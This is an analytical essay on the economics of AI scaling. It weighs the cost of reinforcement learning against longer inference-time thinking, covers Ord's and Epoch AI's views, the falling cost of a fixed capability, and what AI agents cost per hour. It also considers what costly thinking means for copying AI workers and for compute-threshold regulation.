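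Finally, two thirds of the budget goes to inference only if someone will pay for it. In the discussion, Ord's critic expected people to pay much more for models that can do longer and more valuable tasks. Ord answered that many consumers pay roughly $1 a day for AI and guessed that most would not pay much more than $10 in the near future, which leaves room for one tenfold increase in the cost of a query. If Ord is right, this limit on inference spending is a reason to put more into RL, whose cost a company can spread over all its users. However, Epoch AI argues against Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

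### When RL caught up with pre-training

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as generally small compared with spending on pre-training. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a video that included an unlabelled bar chart of the compute used for each generation of its models. In the chart, Grok 4's pre-training and RL compute look about equal. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes the RL run as "pretraining scale", on a cluster of 200,000 processors, with over ten times as much compute as before. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* also reports that xAI used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

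If xAI's statements are taken at face value and both models had equal pre-training, Grok 3's RL used about 10% as much compute as its pre-training, and the tenfold increase in RL for Grok 4 multiplied total training compute by 1.8. Another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. Epoch AI estimates from xAI's vague statements that training Grok 4 took 246 million processor-hours and cost $490 million. If half of that went on RL, ten times as much RL would cost another $2.2 billion, and xAI would prefer this to longer thinking only if it expected to spend more than $1 billion on inference over the model's life. That is a lot for one model, though not absurd for a large AI company. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

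The chart does not show how xAI measured compute. One reader argued online that the two bars are equal in processor time, and that RL may have performed only about a fifth as many operations as pre-training because generating text uses processors less efficiently. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu similarly assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a processor's peak speed and RL 5% to 20%. Processor time is the better measure for the cost of the next increase because it is what a company pays for.

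Ord treats the chart as a sign that the period when RL could be scaled up cheaply was ending. He thought RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity with pre-training but was probably close. In his October 2025 essay he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability from a further 10x of RL, and in the preprint a month later he allowed for one or two jumps from 10x or 100x. A company whose RL stands at 10% of pre-training would pay 1.8 times as much for training to get the 10x, but 10 times as much to get the 100x. Only a company still near 1%, which is not close to parity, could get the 100x for about twice the money.

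Josh You forecast the slowdown before Grok 4 came out. DeepSeek-R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶, at least 170 times as many. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, RL would close a gap of 170 times in about 8 to 15 months. After that, RL compute could also grow only fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take 20 months. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a company would then gain 9 points a year, compared with 45 if it could increase RL compute tenfold every four months.

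The figures from 2026 are mostly consistent with this. *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Across the industry, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If RL's share of compute stays constant, RL compute will take 20 to 30 months to grow tenfold at these rates. A company can increase it faster by moving compute from pre-training, but only until RL takes up most of the budget.

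Cursor had already reached that point with Composer 1.5, in February 2026. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) repeats an estimate that about 85% of the total compute came from Cursor's own post-training. If all of that was RL, using ten times as much RL would multiply the total by nearly 9. Cursor's own bill would grow by an even larger factor, because Moonshot had already paid for the original pre-training of Kimi K2.5, the freely available base of Composer 2.5, and Cursor paid only for the continued pre-training and RL that it added. For its next model, Cursor is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger network from scratch with ten times the total compute, instead of putting the whole increase into more RL on Kimi K2.5, though it may have wanted its own base model for other reasons.

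OpenAI may have followed a similar path. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and RL. It also states that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training. Ho and Berg suspected that o3 had a newer base, so the single-base claim is uncertain. If it is right, OpenAI relied on RL while RL was cheap and returned to pre-training as RL lost its cost advantage. Based on the cost calculation, that is roughly the best strategy for a company with a very large inference bill.

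## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The break-even calculations for RL and longer thinking hold the price of thinking constant. Ord's objection that users pay for longer thinking every time holds for any model on the day it launches. But if an equally good answer costs a tenth as much a year later, the burden is temporary. How long it lasts depends on how quickly the price of reaching a given level of performance (the fixed-capability cost) falls.

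### From 43 million tokens to 5 million

Epoch AI makes this argument in its February 2026 reply to Ord, with an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million at low effort. It used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each one cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 counts tokens, and in this example the improvement measured in tokens is almost three times as large as the improvement measured in cost.

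A threefold fall in cost over eight months is about 5x a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend "very roughly" at 5 to 10x a year.

Several developments lower the cost. A company can train a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a large one (distillation) and sell the small model for less. It can also train a model to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4. Better software gets more tokens out of the same chip. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one at a time. Other methods compress the model's stored record of the text so far, or let each new token draw on only part of it. Each new generation of chips also does more arithmetic per dollar.

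Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning, using only the computation for a single token. Epoch AI does not think RL is driving this improvement, and notes that the improvement may require larger models, whose tokens cost more.

Epoch AI has doubts about how far the trend will go. Models below a certain size may not work well as general agents, however good the reasoning they learned to imitate. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so costs may be falling more slowly for real work than on benchmarks.

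An older price study by Epoch AI found much steeper declines. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year, and the rate across all milestones ranged from 9 to 900 per year. The February reply calls this study less than ideal as evidence, partly because it does not account for reasoning models. The study compared prices per token, and a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it writes 30 times as many of them.

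### Cheaper at a fixed score, more expensive at the frontier

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, then estimated how the logarithm of that cost changed over time with the score, in log-odds, held fixed. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

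For those models, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on OTIS Mock AIME. It fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, but that estimate is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. The rate also varied with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Only part of this fall is technical progress. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Among open-weight models, costs fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about 1.4, which leaves roughly 3x a year for better algorithms (counting distillation and better training data). Gundlach and colleagues, who made these estimates, take the faster fall among all models as a rough sign that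 profit margins are shrinking, which can't continue indefinitely.

Epoch AI imagines an AI that can reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, but at an initial cost of $50,000. The table shows how much the rate of decline matters for such a job. Its last column applies the same rates to an answer that costs 30 times as much as before. Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers were roughly 30 times as long with extended thinking.

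| Fall in cost per year | $50,000 job after one year | After two years | Time for a 30-fold increase to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x (lowest GPQA scores) | $29,000 | $17,000 | 6.4 years |
| 3x (algorithms alone) | $17,000 | $5,600 | 3.1 years |
| 5x | $10,000 | $2,000 | 2.1 years |
| 10x | $5,000 | $500 | 1.5 years |

Even at Epoch AI's rates, the burden lasts for a year and a half to two years, and by then the leading companies will have released several newer models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while the cost of a given capability falls. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best available result costs ten times as much as the previous one did.

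Much of the disagreement between Ord and Epoch AI therefore comes from considering costs at different times. Ord mostly describes what a new level of performance costs at launch, and Epoch AI describes what the same level costs a year or more later. People who always want the best model have to pay the launch cost, but those with a fixed task can wait for the cost to fall.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress accompanied higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the models' log-odds rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at constant cost, so about half of the progress accompanied higher spending. On the mock AIME, the log-odds rose by 2.6 a year, and by 2.2 at constant cost. The researchers suggest that mathematics and coding may have gained more from RL, which does not directly raise the cost of inference.

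The mock AIME result is compatible with Ord's finding that longer reasoning produced 92% of Sonnet 3.7's gain on the same exam, because Ord compared two models by the number of tokens they used, while Gundlach and colleagues compared dozens by their cost in dollars. If tokens become ten times cheaper and a newer model uses ten times as many, Ord would attribute the resulting gain to longer thinking, while Gundlach and colleagues would count it as progress at constant cost. On this exam, customers got most of the improvement without paying much more per problem, but the dollar figures can't show that RL rather than longer thinking produced it.

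### Larger tasks need more tokens

A rising bill at launch can also mean that models are doing bigger jobs. That is why Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, counts only higher spending relative to human cost as inference scaling. Suppose that tokens cost $10 per million and a software engineer costs $120 an hour:

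| Job | Tokens | AI cost | Human cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour task | 400,000 | $4 | $120 | 3.3% |
| Ten-hour task | 4 million | $40 | $1,200 | 3.3% |
| One-hour task with ten times the thinking | 4 million | $40 | $120 | 33% |

The second and third jobs use the same number of tokens, ten times as many as the first. Greenblatt would call only the third one inference scaling. Another tenfold increase in thinking would raise the third job's cost to $400, more than the engineer charges. A model that moved from ten-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks at the same efficiency would still cost 3.3% as much as a person.

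Greenblatt expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, beyond which extra spending achieves less and less. He suspects that the new models of 2025 mostly moved that point to longer tasks, and that most of the year's progress therefore did not come from spending more relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. He makes an exception for the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances were probably ways to make good use of much more compute relative to that human cost.

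His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the view without testing it. One reader suggested an easy test, checking whether inference costs double faster than the length of tasks models can complete.

### What an AI agent costs per hour

Ord had already tried something similar in his December 2025 essay on AI agents, using METR's chart of time horizon against spending. He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If the hourly cost rises as tasks get longer, the models are not only doing bigger jobs but also becoming more expensive relative to people.

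The human engineers on the chart cost about $120 an hour at their cheapest. The models cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3, at their most cost-effective points, which Ord calls sweet spots. Costs were much higher near the limit of what the models could do. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour where its curve levelled off, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks.

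For GPT-5, this means the cost of a task rose 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, while the task became only 2.7 times as long. In a later essay, Ord asks whether an AI benefits as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time. On these figures GPT-5 does not, since a person given 25 times as long could do a job about 25 times the size. Redwood Research similarly suggests that in some domains, especially those where answers are easy to check, doubling the time horizon might take 8 times the compute beyond a certain point.

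Ord found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in spending, and expected practical use to lag further behind the trend over time. But he had only a handful of models, and suspected that the OpenAI costs were several times too high because METR had estimated them from o1's.

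A critic who checked METR's records of individual runs found a more basic problem with Ord's method. The budgets on METR's chart cap spending on each task, while the time horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. Raising the cap from $10 to $100 may not change what GPT-5 spends on a one-hour task, which it often finishes for a dollar or two. But the higher cap lets it complete some tasks of four hours or more, which raises the fitted time horizon. Ord's method then divides the large budget, which only the longest tasks needed, by a time horizon of about two hours.

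In the run data, GPT-5's median cost was $1.29 on the one- to two-hour tasks it completed. The critic calculated that Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. For successful runs near each model's time horizon, the typical cost was about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from older to newer models. When the critic capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, which would be $3.75 an hour for Ord's engineer, time horizons still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as without the cap.

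This is better evidence than Ord's, at least for software tasks of the kind METR uses, and it supports Greenblatt's guess about 2025. It probably understates the models' costs somewhat, because models tend to succeed on the tasks of a given length that need the least work. Counting failed runs raised the costs of o1 and o3 but changed those of most other models little. The critic also had to estimate costs from total token counts, without knowing the split between input and output. The conclusion would still hold if the 3% figure were off by a factor of two or three.

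The falling cost of a given capability doesn't settle this dispute, because both sides are asking what models cost when they are new. Epoch AI separately objects that Ord's essay covers only models that were state of the art at release, so it cannot show how much cheaper their abilities became. Ord accepts that these costs fall, but writes that users would have to wait. If the estimate of $350 an hour for o3 is right, the cost would have to fall 29-fold to reach a tenth of the engineer's rate, which would take one and a half to two years at Epoch AI's rates of decline.

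Waiting for lower prices helps less with tasks that a model often fails. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combines inference costs with Ord's suggestion that an agent's reliability has a half-life, so that its chance of success halves with every additional stretch of work. The cost per success then rises exponentially with task length, while the human cost rises in proportion to it. If one attempt costs c per hour of human work, a person costs w per hour and the half-life is h, the agent is cheaper only for tasks shorter than

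h × log₂(w / c).

With a half-life of two hours and attempts at 1/32 of the human cost, the limit is 10 hours. Making attempts ten times cheaper raises it to about 17 hours, and doubling the half-life raises it to 20. Lower prices therefore make a meaningful difference in this example, although Stakenborg concludes that they can't do so alone. Improving reliability still raises the limit more, and does so sooner. The time horizons in METR's data double in about three months, whereas a tenfold fall in cost takes a year or more. The formula also assumes that the agent starts from scratch after each failure. If it can save its work and correct mistakes along the way, longer tasks cost less than the formula implies.

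### What customers will pay

Even if an AI costs only 3% as much as a person, the bill still grows as the jobs get larger. Ord doubts that most consumers would pay more than about $10 a day, or $3,650 a year, which is already much more than they spend on a computer and a phone. He can imagine $30 a day at most, about the cost of owning a car, and only if people also used AI far more. At today's prices per token, the 1,000-fold increase in inference that he equates with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would raise a bill of $1 a day to $1,000 a day.

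Ord's critic in the online discussion is right that people will pay much more for longer tasks only if a task's value rises fast enough with its length. If a two-hour job is worth twice as much as a one-hour job, customers will pay twice as much for it, but not 8 times as much. A participant in another forum discussion with Ord thought it unrealistic to assume that value rises in proportion to length, and the assumption clearly fails in some cases. For example, a 20-hour project can be worth more than 20 one-hour jobs because an engineer can hand it over once instead of specifying and checking each job. Still, where doubling the length of a task takes 8 times the compute, the longer task would have to be worth 8 times as much to justify the cost. Ord allows that some industrial users, perhaps in programming, might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much per query, but he is sceptical.

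Prices in late 2026 partly support both sides. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Anthropic had announced cuts in August. These cuts fit Epoch AI's trend, though a company under competitive pressure may cut prices before its costs fall. But Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told Fortune that the decline in what customers pay also reflects a shift to cheaper and simpler models. Citadel Securities described a similar split between frontier AI, which a few technology-heavy firms can afford, and the everyday AI that the rest of the economy uses. Ord would expect such a split if most customers don't value the extra thinking enough to pay for it at launch.

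Falling costs also let companies offer more thinking without raising prices. Ord assumes that after one tenfold increase in spending, the amount of thinking per query can grow only as fast as efficiency improves. He estimates that efficiency improves about 3x a year, close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms alone. If scores rise with thinking as they did for o1, tripling the thinking each year adds about 15 points a year on an exam like the AIME, at no extra cost to the user. By Ord's rule, RL compute that grows fourfold a year adds about 9 points a year.

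## What costly thinking does to the economics of copying AI workers

Costly thinking also limits how many copies of an AI can work at once. Before reasoning models, forecasters generally expected human-level AI to be very expensive to train and cheap to run, so the company that trained the first such system would already have enough chips to run a huge workforce of copies. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that hundreds of millions of AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or systems with broadly human abilities) could automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites Amodei's estimate of "millions" of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

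These numbers are so large because training takes far more computation than running. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. With the compute that trained the model, its developer could therefore generate

6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of the network cancels out of the calculation. Ord's rough figure for a model like GPT-4 is 10 trillion training tokens, so the training cluster could generate 30 trillion tokens in the time it took to train the model. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 30 trillion tokens equal 125 million days of work. If training took 100 days, the cluster could then run 1.25 million workers. The true number would be lower, perhaps half, because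 chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

### The same cluster with 30 times the thinking

Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) for running models, and that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is about 40 million tokens per chip per day. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, the number xAI used to train Grok 4, would generate 7.9 trillion tokens a day if each chip matched an H100.

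A token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also tried a second method. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR's software tasks that take a person an hour, which makes 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a full day's work. At $10 per million tokens, the 200,000-chip cluster supports these workforces:

| Tokens for a day's work | Workers | Cost per worker per day | Workers with 30x the tokens | Cost per worker per day with 30x the tokens |
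|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 33 million | $2.40 | 1.1 million | $72 |
| 800,000 | 9.9 million | $8 | 330,000 | $240 |
| 8 million | 990,000 | $80 | 33,000 | $2,400 |

Extended thinking made Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers roughly 30 times longer. An engineer at $120 an hour costs $960 a day, so in the bottom row the longer thinking makes the AI more expensive than the person. But GPT-5 already reasons at length, so for the two lower rows the last two columns describe a later model that needs another thirtyfold increase in length.

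The starting number of AI workers is very uncertain. Epoch AI combined its two methods and estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers on all its inference chips, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers could only do tasks that AI could already do, so the estimate doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

A thirtyfold fall in the workforce also overstates what a developer loses by choosing longer thinking over more pre-training. Reaching the same quality through pre-training would probably have required a larger network, which uses more compute per token. Ord's rule of thumb counts an order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so 30 times the thinking is equivalent to about 11 times the pre-training. Developers usually split such an increase evenly between parameters and data, which would make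 the network about 3.3 times as large. The larger network would have cut the workforce on the same chips by a factor of 3.3, so longer thinking leaves the workforce about 9 times smaller than pre-training would have. Ord writes that a model with 100 times the inference can take on only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable pre-trained one, but the figure is about 5% if the pre-trained model's larger network is included.

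The developer can also reserve long thinking for the tasks that need it, which is impossible with a larger network. If one task in ten takes 30 times the tokens and the rest take no more than before, average use rises 3.9-fold and the cluster still supports about a quarter of the original workforce. However, memory speed can reduce that number further. Epoch AI notes that when a model writes with a very long text in its context, memory speed is usually the limit, so each chip produces fewer tokens.

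### If the first human-level systems cost more than people

If human-level AI is cheap to run, its developer can immediately deploy it for a large profit, then use the money to rent more chips and run more copies. Ord argues in his governance essay that expensive thinking would weaken this feedback loop. Each tenfold increase in thinking can raise the cost of a task by up to ten times, so there may be a period when an AI worker costs more than the person it could replace. During that period, researchers could study the safety of such systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before they changed the economy.

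The developer could also run the same number of copies more slowly. The copies Amodei describes work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and thinking 100 times as long would erase that advantage. Daily output would fall by the same factor either way, but slow copies would be much less useful for urgent jobs.

Access would become less equal, because people with more money could buy better answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. Ord thought this was no longer true of AI, since OpenAI was introducing a tier that cost 10 times as much. He also expects the industry to change, because a few very large companies tend to dominate when each extra customer costs little to serve. Expensive thinking raises that cost and may leave more room for smaller companies.

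Costly thinking also makes a model's weights (its trained parameters) less valuable to a thief who wants to run the model at scale. Suppose training costs $100 million and running the model costs $50 million. Stealing the weights saves two thirds of the total. If the same service needs 100 times as much thinking, running it costs $5 billion and the theft saves only about 2%. For the same reason, models whose weights anyone can download become less attractive to users and spread dangerous abilities less widely.

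But the argument fails for someone who wants only a few answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that appeared eight months after the essay, gives the example of information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. A person with one such question can afford 100 times the thinking, so more models become capable enough to be dangerous. He says inference scaling reduces the value of securing weights only "somewhat". That seems right, since the worst misuse might need very few copies.

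### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The threshold in the EU AI Act is 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as did a US executive order that is no longer in force. Extra inference could let a model below these thresholds perform like one above them. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. His rule of thumb gives a slightly lower figure, about 6 × 10²⁶, which is still above all the thresholds.

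The example requires a model that keeps improving as its thinking grows 10,000-fold, but in METR's tests AI models' performance levels off. Ord acknowledges such plateaus but expects developers to make them occur at higher levels of compute. His evidence is that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini without performance levelling off. But o1-mini was a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show that any single model would keep improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

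The February 2025 essay described inference scaling as breaking the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds. In the GovAI report that October, Ord wrote that it complicates the strategy and that regulators need not abandon thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute benefit from longer thinking too, so the most capable models will probably still be above the line. He discusses several changes:

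- Regulators could add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models whose developers have trained them to use long reasoning. This would catch more of the relevant models but make the rule more complicated.
- They could test what models can do when given a large inference budget. The EU AI Act allows regulators to designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, while SB 53 does not.
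- They could regulate companies instead of individual models, which would also cover systems that a company uses only internally.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account when they assess risks.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a view was emerging in the literature by September 2026 that training thresholds are useful as a first screen but insufficient on their own. The paper sorts possible controls on inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use. It criticizes engineers for proposing ways to verify or control inference without saying how they would fit into regulation, and policy writers for proposing obligations without discussing the mechanisms that could implement them.

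A large training run works best in a single data centre with a huge power supply, whereas a company can spread inference over many smaller sites, which makes it harder to monitor. The GovAI report predicts that this will weaken data-centre monitoring, export controls on chips and rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers.

### Ways back to cheap copies

Falling costs would eventually restore the large workforce. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and companies can also run more copies as they buy more chips. If better algorithms cut the compute per task threefold a year and a company's computing power grows 2.5-fold, the number of copies at a given quality grows 7.5-fold a year. Growth at that rate would make up a thirtyfold loss in about 20 months. This supports the view that compute-heavy thinking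 only postpones mass copying, though the extra 20 months would be valuable to anyone studying the first human-level systems.

A developer may be able to recover faster by training a model to give the expensive model's answers without the long reasoning. This kind of distillation turns a cost per use back into a one-time cost. Suppose a long answer costs 30 times as much as a short one, and the developer buys a million long answers as training examples. Each short answer from the new model saves 29/30 of the cost of a long one, so the developer recoups the cost of the examples after about 1.03 million uses, excluding the cost of training. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT handled around 4 billion messages a day in September 2025, a rate that reaches 1.03 million in less than half a minute.

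DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, is the best demonstration that a developer can repeat this process many times. It started as a network that knew nothing about the game. In each round, the network played 25,000 games against itself while a search program called it thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the results of the games. The improved network made the search stronger in the next round.

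After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network alone was about as good as a human professional, but the ratings imply that it would win only about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Distillation had produced a player that could be copied and run with little compute, but superhuman play still required the compute-intensive search.

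It is unclear whether the cycle works as well for language models. Most office work has no equivalent of the exact score at the end of a Go game. Ord lists several ways the cycle could fail, such as an early plateau or a need for ever-larger networks. He wrote in the GovAI report that the lack of any known success with language models by October 2025 "should give pause". Epoch AI is more confident about ordinary distillation into smaller models, though it has concerns about how brittle those models are.

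If repeated distillation works, it would undo much of what Ord finds reassuring about expensive thinking. The final model would be cheap to copy, and its weights would again be worth stealing. The public might also know little about the model in advance. The inference used to produce the training data counts towards the EU's threshold, but Ord says the law requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market. He therefore recommends that companies disclose what their internal systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

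### How many agents companies run

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most direct evidence. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves. Before June, the organisation's agents ran for less total time than its staff worked. Use is very uneven. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users at the company regularly ran up more than 60 agent-hours a day by running several agents at once.

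The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If both figures describe the same group, the average must be at least $940, because the top tenth contributes at least $700 and the next four tenths at least $240. Dividing by 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher per day gives a cost of at least $300 per agent-workday, or $38 an hour. At these prices, a researcher's agents cost about as much per day as an engineer at $120 an hour, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

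A few agents per researcher is far short of millions of copies. The price of tokens is one reason, and the need for human supervision is another. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set research priorities and judge the results. As long as agents need this much supervision, cheaper tokens alone will not produce an independent workforce.

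Anthropic's costs are similar. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* reports that the company spent about $22 an hour on each automated researcher in an experiment on how weaker models can supervise stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. At $22 an hour, that budget would pay for about 900,000 agents working 2,000 hours a year each, if Anthropic stopped training models and serving customers. If each agent did 30 times as much thinking, the same budget would pay for about 30,000.

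An hour of agent time also doesn't always replace an hour of human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six AI models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which people had already made 33 times faster. METR's very uncertain estimate was that each further 1% speedup had cost about $2,500 in human labour. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000, so a model that spent it all would have needed a 4% speedup to match people on cost. The models made only small contributions.

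A commenter on Ord's RL essay agreed "on the margin" with his governance essay's conclusions but expected every effect to be small, partly because their own 2022 analysis suggested that AI would remain cheaper than hiring a person. Ord replied that another 100-fold increase in inference would not have much impact, but a 1,000-fold or 1,000,000-fold increase would be more of an issue.

The estimates for software tasks show roughly where the effects become large. Successful METR runs cost about 3% as much as a person, so 30 times the thinking would bring an agent to 90% of the human cost, and 100 times would make it three times as expensive as a person until prices fell. The workforce could still be large at that point. A 100-fold increase would cut Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers to 70,000, still several times the roughly 10,000 people it counts at the leading AI companies. If AI could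 do their jobs, a company willing to pay more than human wages could still multiply the number of researchers working on AI. A 1,000-fold increase would leave only 7,000 digital workers.
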